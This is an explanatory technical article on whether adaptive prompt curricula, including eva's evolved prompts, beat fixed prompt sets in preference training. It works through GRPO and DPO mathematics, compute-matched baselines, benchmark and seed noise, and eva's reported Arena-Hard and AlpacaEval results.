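# Do adaptive prompt curricula outperform fixed prompt sets in preference training?

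## What is an adaptive prompt curriculum, and why might it help?

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model generates answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system rates them by how much people would like them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make well-rated answers more likely. Developers normally use a fixed prompt set, which they assemble beforehand and sample without regard to the model's progress. An adaptive prompt curriculum changes which prompts the model trains on in response to its current results. Some curricula only choose among existing prompts, and others have a language model write new ones.

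### One round of preference training

A trainer might draw a batch of prompts from the pool that includes "Write a polite email asking a landlord to repair a broken heater". The current model generates, say, four answers to this prompt, called rollouts. A reward model, a second network fitted to human judgements, scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The optimiser then updates the model using the scored rollouts, and the updated model answers the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. Because the model changes with every update, the trainer has to keep generating fresh rollouts, which often takes up most of the running time.

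*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which people pick the better of two answers and the reward model learns scores r such that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 therefore mean that people would choose the first email about 67% of the time. The model is then trained to maximize the average reward over the prompt pool, minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from the starting model. A curriculum changes which prompts are in that pool.

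Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed for this objective, and it works on pairs of answers. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer to a prompt x, y⁻ for the rejected one, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. For any answer y, let

h(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

which grows as training makes y more likely than it was at the start. The DPO loss for the pair is

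L = −log σ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ),

averaged over all pairs. Lowering it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The gradient carries a factor σ( h(y⁻) − h(y⁺) ), so pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight. DPO began as a method for fixed collections of human comparisons, but a trainer can also let the reward model form the pairs from the model's own rollouts, highest score against lowest. For the landlord prompt that means the 0.9 email against the 0.2 one.

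Group-based policy gradients use all four rollouts. Each rollout gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

The mean is 0.55, so the four advantages are −0.35, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.35. The optimiser raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The best-known method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to prompts whose rollouts earn nearly equal rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows that the undivided advantage differs only by a constant factor from that of RLOO, another common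 method, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. Because the advantages depend on comparison within the group, developers tend to run GRPO with many more rollouts per prompt than older methods needed, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

### Four ways to supply the prompts

With a fixed prompt set in random order, the landlord prompt comes up once per pass, whether or not the model can already write such emails.

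A planned order keeps the same pool of prompts and sets their schedule before training starts. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) built one for DPO in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*. They sampled ten answers per prompt, treated a low mean reward as a sign of difficulty, and trained from easy prompts to hard ones. The landlord prompt, with a mean reward of 0.55, might fall in the middle of the schedule. It would stay there even if the model had learned to write polite emails well by the end of the first quarter of training.

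Selection by current results also keeps the pool, but the trainer draws prompts from it based on the latest rollouts. At the start, the landlord prompt has a reward gap (best score minus worst) of 0.7, so the trainer draws it often. Hundreds of updates later, the four emails might score 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. The gap would then be 0.03, and the trainer would draw the prompt rarely or drop it.

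Prompt evolving creates prompts that are not in the pool. A language model called the creator might rewrite the landlord prompt as "Write to a landlord who has ignored two earlier requests, cite the heating clause in the lease, and stay under 120 words". The model in training, called the solver, then answers the new version. In eva, the system that Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) present in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, the creator is more likely to rewrite prompts with large reward gaps. Evolving is adaptive only because of this selection, since a creator that rewrote the whole pool uniformly would supply new prompts without adapting to anything.

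A planned order differs from selection in the age of the scores it uses. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) call scoring before training offline and scoring during training online. They trained a model of 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO and averaged its results over five benchmarks. Plain GRPO reached 26.3. Dropping problems based on one-time scores from the starting model also gave 26.3, and ordering them by those scores gave 26.7. That difference is negligible, because solving one more problem on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, adds 3.3 points to the AIME result and about 0.7 to the average.

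The age of the scores may not fully explain these results. In the same experiment, when a larger outside model supplied the one-time scores, the averages rose to 28.4 for dropping and 27.8 for ordering, even though those scores were just as static. Xiao and colleagues compared difficulty rankings between two different models and found a rank correlation of about 0.68. Of the roughly 15,000 prompts in each model's hardest quarter, more than 9,000 were in both. If difficulty carries over that well between models, some of it presumably carries over from the start to the end of one training run, so old scores should still have some value.

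Some approaches compromise between the two. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one that re-scores the whole training set with the current model at the start of each stage, and another that scores every batch from its rollouts and discards the useless prompts only after generating their answers. Its own method predicts difficulty before any rollout.

### Why some prompts produce no update

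If all four landlord emails score 0.9, the group mean is 0.9 and every advantage is zero. The prompt then adds nothing to the update, even though generating the answers took as much compute as usual. The same happens if all four score 0.1. A prompt whose answers all get the same score is called a zero-variance prompt.

The argument is cleanest where an automatic checker marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), as in mathematics. Let p be the pass rate, the share of right answers. The mean reward is p, so a right answer has advantage 1 − p and a wrong one has −p. Right answers turn up with probability p and wrong ones with probability 1 − p, and the average squared advantage, which is the reward variance, comes to

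p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, where its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero. The last column of the table follows from a formula in *ThinkPrior* (2026), which gives the probability that a group of G rollouts is unanimous as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Pass rate p | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that 8 rollouts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
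| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | no wrong answers | 0 | 100% |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with k right answers out of G, the mean-centred update equals the variance within the group, k(G − k)/G², times the difference between the average gradient directions of the right and the wrong answers. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong therefore produce no update. They estimate that this would happen in about 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

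GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the preference for p = 0.5. The coefficient becomes the square root of the variance, so a prompt at p = 0.9 gets 60% of the weight of one at p = 0.5, compared with 36% without the division. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, to leading order, the division makes all prompts with mixed results equally learnable. Someone training with GRPO therefore has good reason to avoid pass rates of 0 and 1 but little reason to aim for exactly one half.

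Bae and colleagues also argue for prompts with middling pass rates using a bound that doesn't always hold. They state that the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the starting model and the best model that the penalty β permits is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²) for every β, where p is the pass rate. Their exact expression for this divergence is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, which gives 0.120 at p = 0.5 and β = 1, below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The bound works only as an approximation for large β. At β = 0.1, the exact divergence is 6.7 for a pass rate of 0.1 and 4.3 for a pass rate of 0.5, so by this measure the harder prompt has more room for improvement. The argument from the size of a single update still holds because it does not depend on the bound.

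This carries over only partly to preferences, where reward models give graded scores and exact ties are rare. For scores between 0 and 1, *SCOPE* (2026) uses the known inequality that the variance is at most m(1 − m), where m is the mean score, but the actual variance can be lower. Four emails that all score 0.5, for example, have the ideal mean but no variance, so a trainer working with graded scores should measure the spread directly rather than infer it from the mean.

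When scores in a group are nearly tied, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies differences that may be only noise in the reward model. DPO updates the model on every pair, even a near-tie. At the start of training h is zero for every answer, so a pair with a score gap of 0.01 gets the same weight as a pair with a gap of 0.7, and the model learns a nearly arbitrary preference from the near-tie. If anything, this makes filtering more attractive in DPO than in group-based training, because an uninformative prompt in DPO can do harm as well as waste effort.

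### What adaptation could add, and why it might not

An adaptive curriculum might speed up learning from the same pool of prompts. If 44% of groups provide no learning signal, replacing them with informative ones gives each update up to 1.8 times as many useful prompts. Bae and colleagues connect this with an old idea from education research, that learners progress fastest on tasks just within their reach.

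The other hope is that the model will learn things it could not learn from the existing pool. Once it scores uniformly well on every prompt in the pool, selecting among them no longer helps, and only new prompts can bring back a spread of rewards. Ye and colleagues state both hopes. The second depends on both the creator's skill and the reward model, which must give sensible scores on prompts unlike those it was trained on. They acknowledge that evolved prompts may be that different.

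The opposing view is that a broad random sample is already a good curriculum. A large pool contains prompts of every difficulty, and the group advantage weights them automatically, since a prompt contributes nothing to the update when all its responses get the same reward. Removing such prompts doesn't change the direction of the update. It only makes room in the batch for other prompts, which a larger batch would also do. As the model improves, prompts that were too hard start to give mixed results and contribute to the update, without a scheduler.

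Hard prompts also provide a training signal more often than the label suggests. By the formula in *ThinkPrior*, a prompt with a 5% pass rate still produces both passes and failures in a group of eight rollouts about a third of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, with eight rollouts per prompt, hard prompts on which the model improved slowly contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, against 5.26 for easy ones. Each of the 156 prompts in this slowly improving cohort contributed to at least one update across five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt. So variance in the rewards is necessary for learning but does not guarantee it, and a curriculum that selects prompts for variance may spend training on prompts where the model never improves much.

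Xiao and colleagues found that an easy-to-hard schedule did no better than shuffling the same prompts. This is evidence against planning the order from difficulty scores computed only once, but updating the scores as the model changes might still have worked better.

Broad question sets can also help, though only in some set-ups. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters on four question sets, ranging from 2,000 basic arithmetic questions to 57,000 varied ones. When the text template around each question did not suit the model, narrow sets levelled off at lower scores, and any method that shrinks the pool risks the same result. With a suitable template, the best result came from 8,000 grade-school questions far simpler than the test problems. There, training seems mostly to have brought out abilities the model already had, so a better choice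 of questions could hardly have made much difference.

### The benchmarks

Experiments on preference training mostly report three automatic benchmarks, in which a strong language model replaces human judges. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's on 500 difficult prompts, drawn from 200,000 queries to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval 2 measures a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 everyday instructions. Its length-controlled version, from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. In MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge uses a ten-point scale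 to grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories.

The length control matters a good deal. When Dubois and colleagues asked one model for detailed answers instead of concise ones, its plain win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmarks also differ in how well they distinguish models. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models from early 2024 and found that Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs with confidence and MT-Bench only 22.6%, so a gain of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence of improvement.

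## What must a fair comparison hold equal?

Experiments on adaptive curricula compare at least two training runs, one with the curriculum and one with a fixed prompt set. A fair comparison needs runs of the same size. But size can mean the number of prompts, answers, updates or hours, and runs that match on one of these can differ greatly on another.

### Kinds of budget

The number of distinct prompts is the size of the pool. The number of prompts consumed is the total number of draws, including repeats, so a run that goes through a pool of 10,000 prompts three times consumes 30,000. That run generates 240,000 rollouts at eight per draw, and makes about 117 gradient updates at one per batch of 256 prompts.

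Adaptive curricula also use tokens for work that a fixed prompt set doesn't need. A creator has to write the new prompts, and a trainer who ranks prompts by reward gap first needs several scored answers to each one. Scoring 10,000 prompts with four answers of 400 tokens each takes 16 million generated tokens and 40,000 calls to the reward model. Reusing those answers for training saves some computation, but they go out of date as the model changes.

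Gholipour and colleagues warn that wall-clock time (the hours a run takes), accelerator-hours (those hours multiplied by the number of chips), tokens and money are not interchangeable. For GRESO, a method that skips prompts based on their past rewards, they list up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts, but a rollout phase only 2.4 times as fast and training only 2.0 times as fast. Of the 17 prompt-filtering methods in the survey, 12 have a reported saving in rollout work but no measurement of the time saved.

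### A worked example

Suppose a trainer uses GRPO with 256 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt, and 40% of the prompts drawn have zero reward variance. That share is realistic for a pool with many easy prompts, since eight rollouts all agree 43% of the time at a pass rate of 0.9. A batch of 256 random prompts contains about 154 useful ones. To get 256 useful prompts, the trainer has to draw 256/0.6, or about 427, and generate about 3,400 rollouts instead of 2,048.

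| How the trainer fills the batch | Prompts drawn | Rollouts | Useful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 256 at random | 256 | 2,048 | 154 |
| Keep drawing until 256 are useful | 427 | 3,400 | 256 |
| Take 427 at random | 427 | 3,400 | 256 |
| Predict perfectly which are useful and answer only those | 427 | 2,048 | 256 |

If an experimenter compares the first two methods after 100 updates each, the adaptive arm has generated 67% more rollouts. The fixed arm could have made 167 updates with the same number of rollouts. Matching the number of prompts in the final batch has the same flaw, because that count excludes the 171 discarded prompts.

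A better baseline for refilling is a random batch of 427 prompts, which takes the same compute and yields as many useful prompts on average. If the trainer averages the update over the whole batch, the zero-variance prompts shrink it by 40%, but a higher learning rate can offset that. Refilling still keeps the number of useful prompts steady, whereas in a random batch of 427 that number varies by about 10 either way from one batch to the next and falls if more of the pool becomes too easy.

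Unlike refilling, predicting which prompts will be useful can reduce the number of rollouts per useful prompt. But no real predictor is perfect. One that raised the share of useful prompts from 60% to 80% would still need 320 prompts and 2,560 rollouts per batch, plus the compute used for prediction.

How much time refilling adds depends on the share of each training step spent generating answers. Gholipour and colleagues measured shares of 49% and 58% on two of their own workloads and cite figures from 70% to over 90% elsewhere. At 70%, if generation time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, refilling makes each step 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.67 = 1.47 times as long. A fixed arm given the same number of hours would therefore get 147 updates for every 100 in the adaptive arm.

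The number of extra rollouts also grows as the model masters more of the pool. Once 75% of draws have zero variance, filling the batch takes 1,024 prompts and four times the original rollouts. *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar estimate, that DAPO uses roughly four times as many rollouts as plain GRPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only useful ones.

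For these reasons, Gholipour and colleagues prefer to see the compute needed to reach each level of quality, ideally measured in accelerator-hours, rather than a single score after a set number of updates. They want the whole curve because some methods, including planned prompt orders, trade early progress against late progress. An experimenter who stops while a curriculum is ahead could miss the fixed prompt set overtaking it later.

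### Control arms

Suppose a curriculum that evolves selected prompts beats a fixed prompt set. Each of the following controls tests a different explanation:

- Train on the same prompts for longer, until the fixed arm has used as many rollouts or hours as the adaptive one. If the gain disappears, it came from extra computation.
- Add fresh human prompts from the same source as the pool, as many as the creator writes. If these help just as much, the model needed more prompts, and the creator was only one way to get them.
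- Have the creator rewrite prompts picked at random. Any lead that the full method keeps over this arm comes from adaptation.
- Select from the existing pool by the same score without writing anything new. This shows what adaptation does for prompts the trainer already has.
- Drop prompts at random, in the same proportion as the selection rule drops them. If this works as well, the rule's judgement of which prompts to drop adds nothing.
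- Use the same prompt writer in every arm that has new prompts. Otherwise the gain may come from a stronger writer.

The third and fourth controls, together with the fixed prompt set and the full method, make up a two-by-two design. Gholipour and colleagues recommend the same four settings for any pair of combined methods: the baseline, each method alone, and both together. Suppose win rates were 50% for the fixed prompt set, 51% with adaptive selection alone, 54% with unselected new prompts, and 57% with both. The full method would gain 7 points over the fixed set, but adaptive selection would add only 1 point with the old prompts and 3 with the new ones. Someone who ran only the fixed set and the full method couldn't distinguish this from a case where adaptive selection produced the entire gain.

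A control that drops prompts at random matters most when the curriculum removes prompts permanently. If a trainer removes 4,000 of 10,000 prompts and still makes 30,000 draws, each remaining prompt is drawn about five times instead of three. The extra repetition could help or hurt regardless of which prompts were removed, and the control reproduces it only if it also drops 4,000 prompts.

A prompt writer can also pass knowledge to the solver. The rewritten landlord prompt in the previous section mentions a heating clause in the lease, which a weak solver might not have raised on its own. If the creator is much stronger than the solver, some of the gain may come from such hints, which an arm with human prompts wouldn't have. Using the same creator with and without selection removes this difference, but testing whether the method works with a weaker creator requires another pair of arms.

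Showing that a model improved on its starting point doesn't replace any of these controls. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards. One version of the model still gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. The set-up is unusual, but it shows that training can raise scores for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the training signal.

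### Noise in the benchmark

A benchmark with 500 questions, such as Arena-Hard, gives only an approximate win rate. For a model that wins 60% of the time, the binomial standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

This figure is rough because it ignores ties and mistakes by the judge. The variances of two independent results add, so the standard error of their difference is √2 × 2.2 = 3.1 points. The usual 5% significance test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, about 6 points here. Only the full 7-point difference in the imaginary two-by-two experiment would pass.

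Paired scoring narrows the error by comparing the two models question by question. Suppose model A wins 60% of the questions against the baseline and model B wins 64%. If their results were unrelated, exactly one of them would win on about 236 of the 500 questions. But models that find the same questions hard agree more often, so the number might be only 120, with B winning 70 and A winning 50. The other 380 questions cancel out of the difference, and the standard error becomes

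√(120 − 20²/500) / 500 = 0.022,

or 2.2 points instead of 3.1. B's lead of 4 points is then 1.8 standard errors instead of 1.3, which is better but still falls short of 1.96.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) supports the assumption of 120 disagreements. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, it found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. All of its data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so this rule may be less accurate for win rates decided by a judge.

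Pairing is especially useful when two arms of an experiment start from the same model. In one of Wang's examples, two coding models trained from the same checkpoint were tested on 500 questions at several points in training. An unpaired analysis couldn't separate them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging removes much of the noise that arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

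Repeated evaluations of a finished model show only part of the uncertainty. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated published mathematics models with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, it scored 84.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three seeds. The binomial formula gives 1.6 points for the MATH500 score because it also includes the variation that comes from which questions are in the test.

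Even with this partial measure, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most of the reinforcement-learning methods applied to that model brought no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the one clear exception. They also saw a model's AIME 2024 score change by up to 8 points between computing clusters, which is a good reason to evaluate both arms on the same machines.

### Noise between training runs

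These errors describe two particular models, but training again with another seed produces a different model. In *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on training models to find items on a computer screen, the seed determines which 8,000 prompts enter the run, their order, and which rollouts the model samples. Three GRPO runs from the same starting point ended within 0.9 points of each other on test data like the training data, and within 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside benchmarks.

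Other measurements of the variation between reinforcement learning runs range from about half a point to a few points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds of 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to each of three identical runs and finds a margin of 2 points either way in where performance levels off. In *SD-Search* (2026), which covers models that answer questions using a search engine, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Some of the variation that appears to come from training therefore comes from the small number of test questions.

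Occasionally, a run does much worse than others that use the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from fine-tuning one model three times with the same recipe. In the worst run, the model failed to produce the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe in that work. An experimenter with only one run per arm can't tell whether one of those runs was a similar outlier.

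Even small differences between seeds can reverse a close comparison. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant on AIME problems using three seeds. With one attempt per problem, the variant's accuracy was 0.1 points lower than GRPO's for the first seed, 1.0 higher for the second and 0.5 lower for the third. The main experiment used the second seed, which on its own would have suggested a gain of a full point, but the average gain across all three was about 0.1. The result was more stable for the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, where the variant led by 2.3 to 4.4 points for every seed.

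Seed noise adds to benchmark noise. If seeds add a standard deviation of 1 point to each arm's score, the paired standard error of 2.2 points grows to √(2.2² + 1² + 1²) = 2.6, and a difference has to reach about 5 points to be significant. More test questions shrink only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires more training runs. Seeds can add noise beyond that of the benchmark. In Wang's data, models that differed only in their training seed showed more significant differences than chance would produce on one benchmark, although they showed fewer on another.

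Smaller gains take many more runs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a gain requires roughly 16s²/d² runs per arm under the standard formula for comparing two averages, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the gain. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a 2-point gain would require four runs per arm and a 1-point gain would require 16. With the 4.4-point standard deviation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2-point gain would require about 77 runs per arm.

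Repeating both arms with different seeds is feasible in small experiments. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports results from three seeds each for an adaptive curriculum and plain GRPO on visual Sudoku puzzles. The curriculum's total accuracy was 58.6%, 57.9% and 58.1%. On one group of puzzles, its accuracy varied by 1.2 points between seeds, far less than its 17.6-point lead over another curriculum method, though that other method was not repeated.

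Which runs the experimenter reports also matters. In another of the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Comparing the best of several curriculum runs with a single fixed run could therefore show a large effect that was due only to luck.

Almost all of these spreads come from tasks where a program can check the answer, so they are only a rough guide to preference training. In preference training, the reward model is itself trained, and training it with another seed might change how it ranks the same answers. Repeating only the final stage with one reward model would miss that variation.

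## Do evolved prompts beat a fixed set of the same size?

The most direct test comes from eva, the creator-and-solver system introduced in the first section, because its developers also trained models on equal numbers of fresh human prompts. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the conference version and fullest account, reports that a second round of DPO training on evolved prompts brought the model to a 60.1% win rate on Arena-Hard, compared with 59.8% for a second round on fresh human prompts. Eva had larger leads with other optimisers and in some longer runs, but the largest were due in good part to poor results from the models trained on human prompts.

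### One round of eva

In the offline version, the creator works between rounds of training. Ye and colleagues used 10,000 prompts per round from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 mostly human-written prompts. One round runs as follows:

1. The current solver answers every prompt several times, and a fixed reward model scores the answers.
2. The creator gives each prompt a weight equal to its reward gap.
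3. It draws a quarter of the prompts, 2,500, with probability proportional to weight. The landlord prompt, with a gap of 0.7, is twice as likely to be drawn as a prompt with a gap of 0.35.
4. A language model rewrites each drawn prompt four times, using instructions from an earlier method called Evol-Instruct. Some instructions ask for an extra constraint, more specific details or more reasoning steps, and others ask for a new prompt on a related subject.
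5. The trainer mixes 8,000 of the rewrites with 2,000 of the old prompts.
6. The solver writes six answers to each prompt in the new set. The trainer pairs the best answer with the worst and runs DPO for two passes over the pairs.

The rewrites can drift far from the original prompt. One printed chain begins with a request for a distributed transaction manager in C#. The second rewrite adds unit tests, and the fourth is a request for a flowchart of a system for managing microservices, with the code in Java.

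### Why the creator looks for large gaps

Ye and colleagues derive the weights from a game between creator and solver. The solver's regret on a prompt x is the average reward that the best possible model π* would earn minus the average reward that the solver π earns:

Regret(x, π) = E[ r(x, y) | y from π* ] − E[ r(x, y) | y from π ].

The creator's objective is to maximize regret, and the solver's is to minimize it. An earlier version, *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), reverses the subtraction, which would steer the creator towards prompts that the solver already handles well. But its weights use an absolute value, so the reversed sign doesn't affect the algorithm.

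A creator that selected prompts for low rewards alone would tend to write impossible ones. Selecting for high regret avoids this, because even the best possible model scores badly on a prompt that nobody can answer well, so the regret is small. Ye and colleagues criticize a concurrent safety-training method for this reason, since its prompt writer aims for low rewards.

If the creator and solver reach an equilibrium, the solver has the smallest achievable worst-case regret. Suppose solver A has a regret of 0.1 on letters and 0.6 on code, while solver B has 0.3 on both. In a fixed pool with 80% letters, A's average regret is 0.2, so ordinary training would select A. The minimax-regret rule selects B because its worst case is only 0.3. If eva works as intended, it should therefore help most on prompts that are rare or hard in the original pool, and it might even reduce performance on common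 ones.

This guarantee motivates eva but may not apply to it, because eva may never reach an equilibrium. Ye and colleagues expected direct gradient ascent on regret to make training unstable, so they keep the creator's weights fixed and search for high-regret prompts by picking good candidates and varying them.

They also need a substitute for regret itself, since nobody knows what the best possible model would score. The conference version uses the solver's best rollout in its place:

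gap(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y_base).

Here y⁺ is the rollout with the highest score. The baseline r(x, y_base) is the average score in online training and the lowest score in offline training. Ye and colleagues chose these baselines because they gave the best results. The four landlord emails scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.35 online and 0.7 offline. If the best possible email would score 0.95, the true regret is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. Neither gap has to match the true regret exactly, because only the relative sizes of the gaps affect the sampling.

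The reward gap is a poor substitute for regret when the solver lacks a skill altogether. Four emails that all score 0.1 have no gap, even if a better model would score 0.9 and the true regret is 0.8. Skipping such a prompt is reasonable in the short run, since DPO has no good answer to learn from, but it means that eva can't find the solver's largest weaknesses. Noise in the reward model causes the opposite error, because erratic scores widen the gap between the best and worst answers whatever their real quality. The developers' conference slides, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), list signals of a prompt's usefulness other than reward as an open question.

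Ye and colleagues give another argument for favoring prompts with a large reward gap, which applies to DPO. In the notation of the first section, the model that best trades off reward against the penalty has h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) equal to the reward gap. The landlord pair has a gap of 0.7, so its DPO loss can fall from log 2 = 0.69 at the start of training to −log σ(0.7) = 0.40. With a gap of 0.03, the loss can fall only to 0.68. They suggest that training is more efficient on prompts where the loss can fall further.

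The DPO loss ignores the size of the gap, which weakens the argument. If training repeats the same pair with the same winner, the loss can fall towards zero whether the gap was 0.7 or 0.03. The equation therefore describes an ideal endpoint that training on best-and-worst pairs may not approach, so the case for the gap has to rest on experiments.

### The online version and its buffer

An offline round takes 2,500 updates with batches of eight, so the solver has changed substantially by the time the creator scores the prompts again. For online training, Ye and colleagues built a version that evolves prompts after every update and stores them in a 3,200-prompt buffer.

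During a warm-up, the solver trains on batches of eight original prompts. After each update, the creator takes the four prompts with the largest gaps and writes four new versions of each, which adds 16 prompts to the buffer. At that rate the buffer fills in 200 updates, although the paper reports 400.

From then on, half of each batch comes from the buffer, where prompts with larger gaps are more likely to be chosen, and half comes at random from the original prompts. Each update adds 16 rewrites to the buffer and removes the four buffer prompts that the solver just trained on, plus the 12 oldest. So about three-quarters of the rewrites in this phase never reach the solver, and no prompt stays in the buffer for much more than 200 updates. When the original prompts run out, the solver trains on the buffer alone, and the creator replaces the eight prompts in each batch with eight new rewrites.

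### Results after one extra round

The solver in all these experiments is Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model with 9 billion parameters that Google released in 2024. Before further training, it wins 41.3% of Arena-Hard comparisons against an early version of GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The default reward model is ArmoRM-8B.

Ye and colleagues first trained the model for one ordinary round on 10,000 human prompts. From that checkpoint, one arm continued on 10,000 prompts prepared by eva and another on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts that the model hadn't seen. They ran this comparison with DPO and with three alternatives that use different loss functions, SPPO, SimPO and ORPO. SPPO requires a reward model that compares two answers directly, so its row uses PairRM, a small model of that kind, instead of ArmoRM-8B. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

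| Optimiser | Arena-Hard, round 1 | Arena-Hard, then eva | Arena-Hard, then human prompts | AlpacaEval, round 1 | AlpacaEval, then eva | AlpacaEval, then human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 55.01 | 55.35 | 55.74 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 51.58 | 51.86 | 51.78 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 | 54.29 | 55.85 | 54.40 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 52.17 | 54.39 | 54.00 |

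The main result in the paper's abstract, a rise from 51.6% to 60.1%, compares one round of training with two. With DPO, a second round on human prompts gained 8.2 points, compared with 8.5 for eva. Almost all of the rise therefore came from a second round on different prompts, and it made little difference whether people or eva wrote them. In a side experiment, Ye and colleagues had the solver polish its best answer to each evolved prompt before training, and the result rose from 60.1% to 61.9%. That 1.8-point gain is much larger than the 0.3-point difference between evolved and human prompts.

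Eva leads on Arena-Hard with all four optimisers, by 2.7 points on average. Only the 6.1-point lead with SimPO would be significant by the previous section's rough threshold of 5 points, which accounts for seed noise. The four comparisons also share a base model, a prompt collection and 500 test questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experiments.

Eva's lead varies mostly because the human-prompt results vary. Eva's results range from 58.9% to 60.7%, while the human-prompt results range from 54.6% to 59.8%. The lead is largest with SimPO because a second round of human prompts added only 2.3 points there. Eva may be the more dependable source of prompts, or the SimPO settings may have suited the human prompts badly, in which case a different learning rate might have closed much of the gap.

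On AlpacaEval the advantage nearly disappears. Eva is behind human prompts with DPO and ahead by 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4 points with the other three methods. The binomial standard error for a win rate near 55% on 805 questions is about 1.8 points, so none of these differences is good evidence that either set of prompts is better. The earlier version's results without the length control are just as close, with eva ahead by 0.1 points with SPPO and 0.2 with SimPO but behind by 0.6 with DPO and 0.3 with ORPO.

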